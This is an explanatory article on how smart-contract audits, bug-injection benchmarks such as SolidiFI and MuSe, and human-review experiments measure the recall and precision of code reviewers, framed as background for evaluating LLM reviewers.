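# Seeded flaws in smart-contract auditing and what they show about measuring AI code reviewers

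## Audits, seeded flaws and the meaning of recall

A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner controls it. The program often holds money and pays it out according to rules in its code, so a flaw can let someone take the money. Developers pay other people to look for such flaws, and these audits have left an unusually public record of what careful human readers find and miss. Researchers have also tested automatic tools by planting known flaws in contracts and counting how many the tools find. Both kinds of evidence are relevant to the newer problem of measuring code review by large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, especially when the code was itself written by an AI.

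Most software companies fix a bug by shipping an update. On Ethereum, the most popular blockchain for smart contracts, developers usually cannot change code after deploying it, and owners rarely recover stolen assets, according to the ethereum.org guide *Smart contract security*. Developers can partly get around the first problem by setting up a permanent contract that passes its calls to a replaceable one, but they must plan for this before deployment, and several parties often have to approve the replacement while an attack is under way.

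According to the guide, security defects have caused losses of well over $1 billion. In 2016 an attacker took 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, from an investment fund called The DAO. A year later thieves took $30 million from wallets made by the company Parity, and a separate Parity flaw permanently locked up more than $300 million. The DAO had a type of flaw called re-entrancy. *How Effective are Smart Contract Analysis Tools?* (Ghaleb and Pattabiraman, 2020) illustrates it with a few lines of code in which the contract sends the money before lowering the recipient's balance, so the recipient can call the function again before the balance changes.

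### Audits, contests and bounties

An audit is a paid, time-limited security review of a fixed version of the code, and it ends in a written report. In one small audit, from December 8 to December 17, 2025, the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed five files of a system for distributing tokens. The auditors reported eight issues: one medium, four low and three notes. The developers resolved seven of them. The auditors reported no critical or high issues, but readers can't tell from the report alone whether the code had no such flaws or the auditors missed them.

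In an audit contest, which is open to the public, many reviewers compete for a prize pool over a set period. Code4rena, the platform that claims to have invented the format, says that submissions stay open for one to three weeks and that an average contest has more than 100 reviewers. A judge then decides which submissions are valid and how severe each one is, the reviewers and the project's team get 48 hours to comment, and the platform usually publishes the final report. Reviewers must prove their claims, and the proof counts as insufficient if the judge would need to do extra research or coding to check it. A rejected submission may therefore still describe a real flaw. Code4rena has since announced that it will shut down, and the security company Immunefi is taking on its clients and reviewers (AMBCrypto, *Immunefi takes over Code4rena’s ‘wardens’*, 2026).

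A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in deployed code. In the ethereum.org guide's example, an outsider found a bug in Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, that would have let an attacker create unlimited ether. The outsider told the team and received a large payout. Some projects scale the reward with the money at stake. A bounty that has drawn no reports is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many people looked for flaws. The guide also cautions that audits "won't catch every bug".

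All three arrangements sort flaws by severity, commonly as critical, high, medium or low, but they define these levels differently. The table compares Immunefi's bounty scale with the contest scale in Code4rena's *Severity classifications*.

| Level | Immunefi (bounties) | Code4rena (contests) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | Direct theft or permanent freezing of users' funds; insolvency | No separate level |
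| High | Theft of unclaimed earnings; temporary freezing of funds | Direct loss or theft of assets, or a realistic path to it |
| Medium | Contract stops for lack of tokens; an attacker does damage without profit | Harm to the contract's function or availability, or a leak of value under stated conditions |
| Low | Contract fails to deliver promised returns but loses no value | Assets not at risk, for example behavior that departs from the specification |

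Severity scales also differ in how they treat likelihood. Cyfrin's *Findings Severity*, another set of contest rules, combines impact with the likelihood of a successful attack, so a flaw with high impact and low likelihood is rated medium. It also lists the judge's and the project's discretion as a factor. Immunefi rates bugs largely by impact, although it may downgrade one that requires special privileges or unusual user behavior to exploit. The same flaw could therefore be rated critical in a bounty and medium in a contest. Sherlock's *Understanding Critical, High, Medium, and Low Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* describes each level as a balance between impact and exploitability, which leaves room for the same disagreement. A claim that a reviewer finds 80% of high-severity flaws therefore needs to specify which severity scale it uses.

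### Where the list of right answers comes from

Scoring a reviewer requires a ground truth, the list of flaws the test treats as present in the code. Published work takes this list from three sources.

Seeded flaws are flaws that someone deliberately adds to code to score a reviewer on finding them. The person who planted them can list exactly where each one is and why it breaks the program, but that list leaves out natural flaws, which the code's author, human or AI, made by accident.

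Past audit reports supply natural flaws, and EVMbench, a test of AI auditors, uses them. In *On the Shoulders of Giants*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to extract 7,711 findings from 388 Code4rena reports. Of these, 1,048 are high risk, 2,443 medium and 782 low, while the other 3,438 are non-critical remarks or suggestions for reducing the fees for running a program. A list of this kind holds only what earlier reviewers noticed and judges accepted, so a new reviewer can match all of it and still miss flaws that no earlier reviewer found.

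Attacks and later fixes reveal flaws that reviewers missed or that no one had looked for. The security company SlowMist keeps a public list of attacks. One entry, from October 28, 2026, concerns a lending pool whose code wrongly treated a scheduled repayment as received when the date changed. This restored about $1.013 million of borrowing capacity, and an attacker drew that sum a second time. An attack like this proves that the flaw was real. But attackers choose profitable targets, so the list doesn't fairly represent flaws in general. It also needs sorting, because not every attack exploits a contract flaw. In one entry for the previous day, a thief used leaked private keys to empty 29 users' wallets and exploited none of the platform's contracts.

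An LLM reviewer is a large language model, usually run as an agent with tools, that reads code and reports flaws. In a test of LLM reviewers, a judge is the person or model that decides whether a report matches a flaw in the ground truth. Contest judges do a related job, and their rulings help create the lists of flaws that researchers later use to score LLM reviewers.

### Recall and precision

Two ratios do most of the work in this field:

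recall = ground-truth flaws found ÷ ground-truth flaws present

precision = reports that describe real flaws ÷ all reports made

Suppose a tester seeds 20 flaws in a program and a reviewer finds 10 of them. Recall is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. But 20 flaws is a small sample, and a reviewer whose true rate is somewhat higher or lower could easily have found 10 by luck. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 70%. With 200 seeded flaws and 100 found, the interval would shrink to about 43% to 57%. Both calculations treat the flaws as independent trials. If half of the seeded flaws are copies of one mistake, a reviewer who knows that mistake finds every copy, and the true uncertainty is greater.

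Suppose the same reviewer filed 40 reports: the 10 seeded flaws, 15 natural ones and 15 false alarms. Precision is 25 ÷ 40, or 62.5%. A tester who checked the reports only against the list of seeded flaws would count the natural ones as false alarms too and get 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. A seeded test can therefore measure recall on the seeded flaws with almost no extra work, but measuring precision fairly requires someone to examine every remaining report.

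Precision also depends on how much of the test material is flawed. Zhang and colleagues asked four models whether samples from their collection were vulnerable. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a precision of 0.918 and a recall of 0.869, and was right on 81.3% of the samples. These three figures are possible together only if about nine in ten samples counted as vulnerable. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would have had a precision of about 0.90 and perfect recall, and been right more often than GPT-4o.

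### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

The owner of a contract cares about the natural flaws, and above all about how many remain. Software testers had a method for estimating this long before smart contracts existed. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, credits the seeding idea to H. D. Mills, the IBM software engineer Harlan Mills, and traces the statistics to wildlife counts. To estimate the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, tags them, puts them back and later makes a second catch. The tagged share of that catch should be close to the tagged share of the whole lake. In a program, the seeded flaws play the part of the tagged fish:

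natural flaws present = natural flaws found × seeded flaws planted ÷ seeded flaws found

In the example above, the reviewer found 15 natural flaws and 10 of the 20 seeded ones. The estimate is 15 × 20 ÷ 10 = 30 natural flaws, of which 15 are still in the code. The 1977 report reaches the same estimate with an extra step. It takes all 25 flaws the reviewer found, multiplies by the 20 seeded and divides by 10, which gives 50 flaws of both kinds, and then subtracts the 20 seeded ones. Simon Fraser University's course page *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* gives students a larger example, in which testers find 73 of 100 seeded faults and 219 actual ones. The formula gives 300 actual faults, with 81 still to find.

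The estimate varies widely when the numbers are small. In an example from the 1977 report, a program has 80 natural errors and 20 seeded ones, and a debugger finds 25 errors in total. If 5 of the 25 are seeded, the formula gives the correct estimate of 80 natural errors. If 4 are seeded, it gives 105, and if 6 are seeded, it gives 63. In the running example, dividing the 15 natural flaws found by each end of the 30% to 70% interval gives a range of about 21 to 50. This range is rough because it treats the 15 as fixed. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, showed how to calculate proper confidence limits for Mills's method.

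Seeding more flaws narrows the confidence interval, but the estimate still assumes that seeded and natural flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose the reviewer in the example finds 50% of the seeded flaws and 15 natural ones. The formula then estimates 30 natural flaws in total. If the reviewer found only 25% of the natural flaws, there were 60, twice the estimate. If the rate was 75%, there were only 20, and the estimate is too high. The confidence interval reflects neither error, because it measures only sampling error and is calculated under the same assumption.

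The 1977 report starts from what it calls a "rash assumption" that the process basically works, and it notes a general impression that any debugger quickly finds some errors while others remain hard to find. It also explains how this can bias the tagging version of the method, where a first debugger's finds replace the seeded errors. If some errors are harder to find than others, both debuggers collect the easy ones and the estimate is too low. If the two debuggers work in different ways, they are "fishing in different waters", so their finds overlap too little and the estimate is too high. Cook's note on the same two-tester estimate calls the idea that all bugs are equally hard to find its "most questionable assumption", but allows that it may hold among bugs of one kind.

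The 1977 report develops a version of one possible fix, which is to sort the errors by difficulty and make a separate estimate for each class. Suppose the 20 seeded flaws were 10 easy and 10 hard, and the reviewer found 8 of the easy ones and 2 of the hard ones, along with 9 easy and 6 hard natural flaws. The formula then gives about 11 natural flaws in the easy class and 30 in the hard class, for a total of 41 instead of the 30 estimated without sorting. Someone still has to put every flaw in the right class, and the method still assumes that seeded flaws resemble natural ones within each class, though this is a weaker assumption than before.

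The Simon Fraser page quotes a standard guide to software engineering on another risk of seeding: "Inserting faults into software involves the obvious risk of leaving them there". For code that will hold money and be hard to correct, this is a good reason to plant flaws only in a copy.

Seeding is well documented in research on tools. Ghaleb and Pattabiraman injected 9,369 bugs into 50 contracts to test six automated code scanners. Such studies don't show that audit firms plant flaws to test their own auditors, and the contest procedure that Code4rena describes has no step for planting any. A client who receives an audit report with no critical findings should not assume that the auditors' recall has been measured.

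## Detection tools tested on injected bugs

Automatic scanners are easier to test than human auditors, because running one on thousands of altered contracts takes little more than computer time. Later work on planting bugs in smart contracts usually refers to SolidiFI, the system Ghaleb and Pattabiraman used to inject their 9,369 bugs. They built it to test static analysis tools, which look for flaws by examining a program's code without deploying it. The tool versions they tested date from around the end of 2019, so the scores are out of date. The method is still worth following step by step, because the main arguments about seeded tests are about choices like theirs.

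### How SolidiFI plants a bug

SolidiFI starts from a pool of short pieces of code, each of which creates a known vulnerability. Ghaleb and Pattabiraman prepared them in advance in Solidity, the most common language for Ethereum contracts. The pool covers seven types of flaw:

- Re-entrancy: the type of flaw that The DAO had.
- Timestamp dependence: the contract relies on a block's recorded time, which the operator who assembles the block can shift a little.
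- Unchecked send: anyone can call a function that pays out the contract's money.
- Unhandled exception: a payment fails and the contract carries on as if it had succeeded.
- Transaction-order dependence: the result changes if two transactions in the same block swap places.
- Integer overflow or underflow: a number leaves the range that its variable can hold and wraps around, so a very large value can become a small one.
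- Misuse of `tx.origin`: the contract checks who started a chain of calls when it should check who is calling it now.

Ghaleb and Pattabiraman picked these types because the tools' developers said the tools could detect them, and because attackers had exploited such flaws before.

A bug can be injected only where the contract will still compile. Solidity doesn't allow one function inside another, for example, so a bug that is a whole function can't go inside an existing one. SolidiFI therefore uses the compiler to turn the contract into an abstract syntax tree, a map of how its statements sit inside blocks and its blocks inside functions. It searches the tree separately for each form a bug can take (a single statement, a block such as an "if" clause, or a complete function) and lists every place where that form would compile. It also lists existing code that it could rewrite into a vulnerable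 form and existing safeguards that it could weaken. Then it plants a bug at every place on the list and logs their locations as the ground truth.

SolidiFI can inject a bug in three ways. It can insert a ready-made piece of code. It can rewrite existing code, for example by shrinking a variable from 256 bits to 8 so that it overflows much sooner. Or it can disable a safeguard, such as the command that cancels a withdrawal when the payment fails.

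One of the ready-made functions misuses `tx.origin`:

```solidity
function bug_txorigin(address _recipient) public {
    require(tx.origin == owner);
    _recipient.transfer(this.balance);
}
```

The second line should let only the owner send out the contract's balance. But `tx.origin` is the account that started the chain of calls. If an attacker tricks the owner into using a malicious contract, that contract can call this function, pass the check and name the attacker as the recipient. A safe version would compare the owner with `msg.sender`, the immediate caller. The function's name shouldn't matter to a static analysis tool, but it would reveal the bug to a human or an LLM.

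### What the six tools missed

Ghaleb and Pattabiraman took 50 real contracts, 39 to 741 lines long and 242 on average, from Etherscan, a public site that lists Ethereum contracts with their source code. They injected one type of flaw at a time, with an average of about 27 bugs in each altered contract. They then ran six free tools, with a limit of 15 minutes per contract and flaw type, and scored each tool only on the types it was supposed to detect. A bug counted as found only if the tool reported both the right line and the right type.

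False positives were harder to count because the original contracts might contain natural flaws. Ghaleb and Pattabiraman accepted a report as correct if most of the tools that could detect the flaw agreed on it. They then inspected up to 20 of the remaining reports for each tool and bug type and scaled up the result. In their example, a tool makes 100 reports and the majority rule accepts 60. If 16 of 20 inspected reports are false, the estimate is 80% of the remaining 40, or 32 false positives. This method misses false alarms that most of those tools share, so the estimates are probably too low.

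Each cell in the table gives the number of injected bugs a tool missed, followed by its estimated number of false positives. A dash means the tool was not supposed to detect that type of bug. The last row gives the share of injected bugs each tool found, counting only the types it was supposed to detect.

| Flaw type | Injected | Oyente | Securify | Mythril | SmartCheck | Manticore | Slither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
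| Re-entrancy | 1,343 | 1,008 / 0 | 232 / 12 | 1,085 / 43 | 1,343 / 0 | 1,250 / 6 | 0 / 71 |
| Timestamp dependence | 1,381 | 1,381 / 0 | – | 810 / 0 | 902 / 0 | – | 537 / 0 |
| Unchecked send | 1,266 | – | 499 / 4 | 389 / 3 | – | – | – |
| Unhandled exception | 1,374 | 1,052 / 10 | 673 / 0 | 756 / 0 | 1,325 / 6 | – | 457 / 0 |
| Transaction order | 1,336 | 1,199 / 24 | 263 / 97 | – | – | – | – |
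| Integer overflow | 1,333 | 898 / 801 | – | 1,069 / 3 | 1,072 / 2 | 1,196 / 9 | – |
| `tx.origin` | 1,336 | – | – | 445 / 0 | 1,239 / 0 | – | 0 / 0 |
| Recall | | 18% | 69% | 43% | 13% | 9% | 82% |

Slither had the best recall and found every re-entrancy and `tx.origin` bug. It also made 79 re-entrancy reports that the majority rule did not accept, and an estimated 71 of these were false. The estimate excludes another 1,807 reports of problems outside the seven bug types. Ghaleb and Pattabiraman wondered whether Slither's high recall was due to the large number of reports it made. False alarms are also common on real contracts. In *Why Smart Contracts Reported as Vulnerable Were Not Exploited*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) examined 4,364 contracts that automatic detectors had reported as vulnerable and judged 75% of them unexploitable.

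The scores depend heavily on the rule for counting a bug as found. SmartCheck flagged the right line for 1,237 of the 1,343 re-entrancy bugs but gave the wrong reason every time, so the table lists its recall on that type as zero. If flagging the right line were enough, that recall would be 92%, and Slither's overall recall would rise from 82% to 98%. The paper's summary uses this lenient count for its range of 129 to 4,137 undetected bugs, which makes the tools look better than the table does.

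Some misses also occurred because a tool crashed or failed to process a file, which reveals little about its ability to recognize flaws. The 50 files contained 123 contracts, and Manticore crashed on 83 of them when they had re-entrancy bugs and on 73 when they had overflows. Securify failed on 17 of its 200 altered files, and excluding those files cuts its misses from 1,667 to 975. A client who needs a working tool may reasonably count these failures as misses, but a researcher studying which flaws a technique can recognize should count them separately.

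Ghaleb and Pattabiraman also checked that the missed bugs were real. They put altered contracts on a test network and attacked five missed bugs of each type except transaction order, because exploiting those bugs would have required them to act as a block's operator. All 30 attacks worked. The tools missed bugs for different reasons. SmartCheck searches for fixed patterns in the code, and in one trial it stopped detecting a timestamp bug after a small rewording that did not change the program's behavior. Mythril explores the possible paths through a program, and it missed more bugs in large contracts, which have more paths.

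### The same flaws planted differently

Iuliano, Allocca and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Solidity Smart Contracts*, injected flaws by rewriting existing code, on a much larger scale. Their tool, MuSe, uses mutation, which means making small changes to code automatically according to fixed rules. It has six rules, each of which turns a particular code pattern into a flaw. They applied the rules to 47,398 real contracts, producing 350,493 altered versions, and compared Slither's reports before and after the change. The table leaves out the versions on which Slither failed to run.

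| What MuSe does to the code | Altered versions scored | Slither's recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removes the check on a low-level call to another contract | 4,876 | 100% |
| Removes the check on a `send` payment | 3,570 | 100% |
| Puts a call or payment inside a loop | 55,824 | 81% |
| Discards the value that a function returns | 206,042 | 61% |
| Replaces `msg.sender` with `tx.origin` in a check | 64,702 | 34% |
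| Lets any user choose whose code the contract runs | 149 | 10% |
| All six | 335,163 | 60% |

The overall figure of 60% is a poor measure of Slither's usefulness. Discarded return values make up 61% of the sample because assignments are very common in code, and a different mix of flaws would have given a different average.

Slither found all 1,336 of SolidiFI's `tx.origin` bugs but only about a third of MuSe's. The version of Slither may have changed between the studies, but Iuliano and colleagues found a better explanation in the code. Many contracts put the ownership check in a modifier, a reusable condition that a programmer attaches to several functions. Slither often missed bugs there, and it also missed them in checks that combined several conditions. MuSe changed checks wherever programmers had written them, including in these places. Recall on `tx.origin` bugs therefore depends partly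 on how they were planted, even though the flaw has a precise definition. For ignored payment failures, Slither did better on MuSe's bugs, finding all of its unchecked calls and payments but only 67% of SolidiFI's unhandled exceptions.

MuSe also shows that some bugs logged as planted are not real vulnerabilities. Iuliano and colleagues checked a random sample of 384 altered contracts by hand and found that the injection had failed in 20, or about 5%. A typical cause was a new loop counter with the same name as an existing variable, which stopped the contract from compiling. Their rule for injecting the last type of flaw often changed code in the constructor, which runs only once, when the developer deploys the contract, and they concede that nobody could exploit the flaw there. Slither may therefore have been right not to report some of the 134 flaws counted as misses for that type. Discarding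 a function's result often left a variable with no value, and 67% of these changes also introduced other vulnerabilities or signs of poor code.

*MuSe* (2026) presents the tool as a plugin for Remix, an editor for Solidity code, with the same six rules. Other researchers have used language models to try to plant more natural bugs. Migliaccio, Natella and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Vulnerability Injection in Smart Contracts Using Large Language Models*, targeted 49 types of vulnerability in 14 contracts in which scanners had found no serious flaws. One model judged which types could fit into each contract, and another wrote the flaw. Each flaw had to stay within a single function, add no functions or stored variables, and preserve the program's overall logic. The researchers then checked that the result compiled and ran, followed these rules, still did its original job and contained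 the intended flaw.

The models produced nearly 1,000 candidates. After the researchers removed duplicates and ran the checks, 32 contracts remained, covering 25 types of flaw. These were mostly simpler contracts with flaws that show up as a local pattern in the code. Candidates failed most often at the check that the contract still did its job. MuSe's hundreds of thousands of mutants did not go through this check. A test that requires a working contract with one believable flaw may have far fewer examples, at least with the models and prompts used here.

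### The same tools on natural flaws

If injected bugs represent natural ones well, tools should detect natural bugs of the same type about as well. Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali (2026) allow a rough comparison in *Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?*. They criticize SolidiFI for relying on synthetic bugs, which may lack the complexity and variety of real ones. They tested tools on 653 real contracts, 378 vulnerable and 275 safe, using labels from earlier datasets and audit reports that they checked by hand. The test covered re-entrancy, integer errors and "suicidal" contracts, which an unauthorized person can destroy.

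Three of their six tools were also tested in the SolidiFI study. The table shows both studies' results for these tools. A SolidiFI bug counts as found only if the tool identified its type correctly.

| Tool | Re-entrancy, injected | Re-entrancy, natural | Integer errors, injected | Integer errors, natural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oyente | 25% | 97% | 33% | 71% |
| Mythril | 19% | 20% | 20% | 11% |
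| Slither | 100% | 99% | – | – |

Slither and Mythril score much the same on re-entrancy in both tests, but Oyente goes from poor to excellent. The two studies defined re-entrancy differently, so this doesn't prove that SolidiFI's bugs were unnatural. Abdelaziz and colleagues looked for contracts that send money with the `call` command before updating their records, which is the pattern Oyente's developers built it to find. Ghaleb and Pattabiraman also planted versions that use `send`, which passes along so little gas, the budget for running code, that a repeat call should fail unless gas prices change. Oyente wasn't made to detect those, although it missed some of the `call` versions as well. The scoring also differs. In the 2026 study, tools are scored on whether they identify a contract as vulnerable, so one correct report is enough, while in SolidiFI a tool has to find all of about 27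 planted bugs.

In the newer study, the tools' performance was still uneven. Slither missed only 1% of the re-entrant contracts, but it also flagged 18% of the safe ones in that group. It missed 49% of the suicidal contracts, the lowest rate among the four tools able to detect them. Osiris, which specializes in integer errors, missed 13% of the contracts with those errors and flagged 20% of the safe ones. DLVA, which uses machine learning, missed 98% of the re-entrant contracts. False alarms take time to check and can also lead people to ignore warnings. Of the 150 developers and auditors whom Abdelaziz and colleagues surveyed, a third gave excessive false positives as a reason for ignoring them.

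An owner can't learn from these results how many of a contract's flaws a tool would find. Abdelaziz and colleagues excluded price manipulation and attacks with flash loans, which are borrowed and repaid within a single transaction, because the tools would have detected almost none of them. The flaws in their sample occurred naturally, but they too selected types that the tools could handle.

### How much lies outside the tools' reach

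Three studies of natural flaws suggest what such selection leaves out. In the oldest, *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (2019), Groce, Feist and colleagues examined 246 findings from 23 audits by the security company Trail of Bits. They estimated that static analysis could plausibly detect 65 of the findings (26%), and dynamic testing, which runs the program on many inputs, 91 (37%). Together the two approaches could plausibly detect just over half of all findings and 21 of the 27 that were both severe and easy to exploit.

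These are optimistic upper limits. Dynamic testing usually requires someone to write down a property that the contract must never violate, such as "only the owner can create new tokens", and thinking of the right property is already much of the auditor's work. The auditors used automatic tools in 21 of the 23 audits but explicitly credited a tool with only four findings in their reports, all from Slither, though tools may have contributed to others without a mention. Groce and colleagues also had a separate team examine 393 findings from two other companies, and the shares that one approach or the other could potentially detect were 51% and 52%.

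In *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts* (2023), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one that compiled the 2026 collection of Code4rena findings) looked only at flaws that could directly cost someone money. They listed the 17 types of bug that 37 published tools could detect and assumed that every tool worked perfectly on its types. Even under that assumption, none of the tools could detect 271 of 341 bugs from Code4rena contests, or 35 of 44 bugs that attackers had exploited or outsiders had reported in deployed contracts. Both shares are 79.5%. As a check, the team ran Slither and Oyente on the bugs it had classed as undetectable, and neither tool found any.

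Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools*, ran five automatic tools on the contracts involved in 127 attacks that had cost $2.3 billion in total. Only 32 of the attacks exploited a type of flaw that at least one of the tools could detect, and the tools found the flaw in 11 of the 127 cases (9%). All 11 were re-entrancy bugs. Slither found all of them, and Mythril found one.

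The three results are closer than they first appear. In each study, tools that run without human help could find roughly a fifth to a quarter of the flaws. Groce and colleagues' figure rises to about half when they include tests that need human-written properties. Chaliasos and colleagues similarly estimate, though they did not test this, that tools with such input might have prevented up to 75 of the 127 attacks (59%).

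According to Chaliasos and colleagues, none of the 127 attacks involved integer overflow, timestamp dependence or unhandled exceptions, yet these account for 4,088 of SolidiFI's 9,369 bugs, or 44%. The most common cause, missing program logic or a missing sanity check, was behind 42 attacks. Manipulation of the prices that a contract relies on was next, with 29. SolidiFI has no snippets for either cause. MuSe's rules don't cover price manipulation either, and Iuliano and colleagues chose their six types partly because Slither could detect them with at least medium confidence.

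### What injection can and can't stand in for

The natural samples have biases of their own, and some of them make tools look worse than they are. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out that developers may have used tools to remove the easy bugs before a contest began, leaving only the rest for the contest records. Zhang and colleagues, who compiled the 2026 collection, note that contest prizes also strongly encourage reviewers to skip flaws a machine could easily find and look for complex ones. The absence of overflow attacks could be partly due to the tools, or to the Solidity compiler, which has added overflow checks automatically since version 0.8.0. That change has made some old benchmarks less relevant. In *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities, Tools, and Benchmarks*, Iuliano and Di Nucci (2024) found only two datasets of contracts written for version 0.8, although real projects used that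 version most.

The best argument for injection is that a planted bug, unlike an audit finding, doesn't depend on an earlier reviewer having noticed it. Injection also produces large samples quickly. SolidiFI took 25 seconds on average to fill a contract with bugs, and researchers can repeat the same test on new tools or new versions of old ones. They can also keep the flaw the same and change the code around it, which is how Iuliano and colleagues discovered that Slither often overlooked modifiers. A collection of audit reports would rarely contain enough examples of one mistake to show such a gap.

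Critics usually say that injected bugs are local patterns, while the flaws that cost money lie in business logic, the rules about who may do what and who owes what to whom. They are mostly right, but flaws in business logic can be local too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a token contract from the project Redacted Cartel. Like many tokens, it let an owner give other people an allowance to spend. After a transfer, the contract should have reduced the allowance of the person who made it. Because of one wrong variable, it calculated that person's new allowance from the recipient's. A stranger could therefore send zero tokens to someone with an allowance of 10 and get an allowance of 10 too. Several rounds of auditing, including tool scans, missed the flaw before an outsider reported it and received $560,000.

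A mutation tool could make that edit instantly, but it cannot distinguish this swap of variables, which lets a stranger take money, from most other swaps, which would break the contract in an obvious way or do nothing. To plant such flaws on purpose, someone has to understand what the contract is for, and SolidiFI and MuSe save labor by not requiring that. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues sorted 84% of the contest bugs that detection tools could not find into six recurring categories, such as accounting errors and related records that no longer match. A tester could plant examples of these, although each would need fitting to the contract. The remaining 16% were each specific to one project and had no general pattern to copy.

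Slither's 82% recall in SolidiFI can't be used to estimate the number of natural flaws left in a contract. That estimate would assume that seeded and natural flaws are equally easy to find, but most of the serious natural flaws belong to types that were never in the test. Injection has a better record within a single, well-defined type. Slither found all 1,343 of SolidiFI's re-entrancy bugs, 94 of the 95 re-entrant contracts in the 2026 study and 11 of the 13 re-entrancy flaws behind the attacks that Chaliasos and colleagues examined. But re-entrancy made up only 2% of the findings in Trail of Bits' audits.

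## Human reviewers tested on seeded flaws

Tests of people are much smaller than the scanner tests. In the main experiments, each person looked for one to four planted flaws in a short piece of code. That is too few to say much about types of flaw, but enough to show how much reviewers differ and how much their instructions matter.

### Four flaws in a Solana contract

For *Defying the Odds* (2024), Andreina, Giesen and colleagues asked 35 developers to review a contract for Solana, a rival of Ethereum whose contracts are written in Rust. The researchers found 19 on the freelancing site Upwork, one on a similar site and 15 through Solana's online communities. The developers had an average of 1.6 years of experience with Solana and 1.3 years of reviewing its contracts, and each earned $50. Another 20 people finished the survey, but the researchers discarded their answers as spam or otherwise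 unreliable.

The researchers wrote the contract themselves. It ran a small marketplace for tokens and other items, and its three files contained four flaws of three types:

- Missing signer check: the contract checks that a transaction names an item's owner, but not that the owner signed it. An attacker can therefore force the owner to accept a bad offer.
- Integer overflow (two flaws): to send tokens to several people, the contract multiplies the amount by the number of recipients and checks that the sender has enough. With two recipients and an amount of 2^63, the total is 2^64, one more than a 64-bit variable can hold. It wraps around to zero and the check passes. A second, less obvious overflow lets a buyer pay very little for a huge number of tokens.
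- Arbitrary cross-program invocation: the contract asks a business partner's program for the value of a coupon without checking that the program really is the partner's. An attacker can substitute a program that sets the value at millions of tokens.

The files also contained six distractions, such as one-letter variable names and very long lines, which made the security flaws stand out less. The researchers planned for the study to take 90 minutes. They didn't mention security, because they wanted to see what developers do by default. Participants commented on the code, suggested fixes and decided whether each file was ready for release.

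| File | Lines | Seeded flaw | Reviewers who found it | Releasable | Releasable with minor risks | Not releasable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `item.rs` | 120 | Missing signer check | 4 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| `tokens.rs` | 140 | Two integer overflows | 4 found one, none found both | 14 | 12 | 9 |
| `partner.rs` | 60 | Arbitrary cross-program invocation | 2 | 14 | 10 | 11 |

Seven of the 35 reviewers (20%) found at least one flaw, and nobody found all four. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 36%. According to the paper's text, three people found at least two flaws, but its table of overlaps is consistent with only two, one who found flaws in two files and one who found flaws in all three. The reviewers made 10 of 140 possible finds, an average recall of 7%.

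Twenty-nine reviewers (83%) would have released at least one of the flawed files, if "releasable with minor risks" counts as a yes. Reviewers refused to release a file 32 times, but in 23 of those cases they had not found its seeded flaw. A test that scored only the final decision would have counted those 23 rejections as correct.

Low recall here is not purely a security problem, since only five of the 35 participants mentioned any of the distractions. Many may have been reading quickly, or may not have thought bad variable names were worth a comment. The median time for all three files was about 52 minutes, and times ranged from 7 minutes to more than six hours. Five participants mostly worked out what the code did instead of criticizing it. Excluding them changes little, and 23 of the remaining 30 still found nothing.

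Familiarity with a type of flaw also did not ensure that participants found it. In the questionnaire, 25 participants said they were fairly or completely confident about explaining and preventing missing signer checks, but only four found the one in the code they reviewed.

### Ethereum developers who knew to look for flaws

Sharma, Zhou and colleagues (2022) got much better results from 29 Ethereum developers in *Exploring Security Practices of Smart Contract Developers*. They told participants to look for security vulnerabilities, gave them up to 25 minutes and let them use any tool or website. Each person reviewed one of two versions of a standard token contract. One version had a re-entrancy flaw and an unchecked call to another contract, and the other had an integer overflow and a function that anyone could call to take over the contract's settings.

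Eight participants found both flaws in their contract, eight found one and 13 found none. That is 24 finds out of a possible 58, an average recall of 41%. Re-entrancy was the easiest to find, at 53%, and integer overflow the hardest, at 29%, although each of these figures comes from only about 15 people. Four participants also reported flaws that weren't real.

Experience seemed to matter a lot. The 10 developers with less than a year of experience averaged 15% recall, compared with 55% for the 19 with two to five years. Andreina and colleagues found practically no correlation between experience and the number of flaws found, but 28 of their 35 participants scored zero, so scores varied little to begin with.

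Tools and documentation did not make up for missing knowledge. About a quarter of the participants ran a static analysis tool, and several of them still missed flaws. One developer who found both flaws suspected the re-entrancy bug from reading the code, then used Slither to confirm it. Another reviewed the same contract, searched online for "Reentrancy", read OpenZeppelin's reference code and concluded, "I don't see anything major."

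The instruction to look for security flaws may explain part of the gap between 7% and 41%, but the two studies differ in many other ways, including the language, the flaws and the participants. Sharma and colleagues had also interviewed everyone about security just before the task, which they concede may have improved the results. Measuring the effect of instructions requires an experiment that varies them on the same code.

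### What a prompt changes

Larissa Braz, a researcher at the University of Zurich, and several colleagues ran two such experiments online with ordinary Java code. In the earlier one, reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), they gave 146 participants a change of about 140 lines to a system for managing employees' vacations. Each participant's version had one of two vulnerabilities, both caused by a failure to check user input. One was SQL injection, a textbook flaw in which the program pastes user input into a database command, so that a carefully written input can change the command. The other let an employee buy a negative number of vacation days and receive money instead of paying it.

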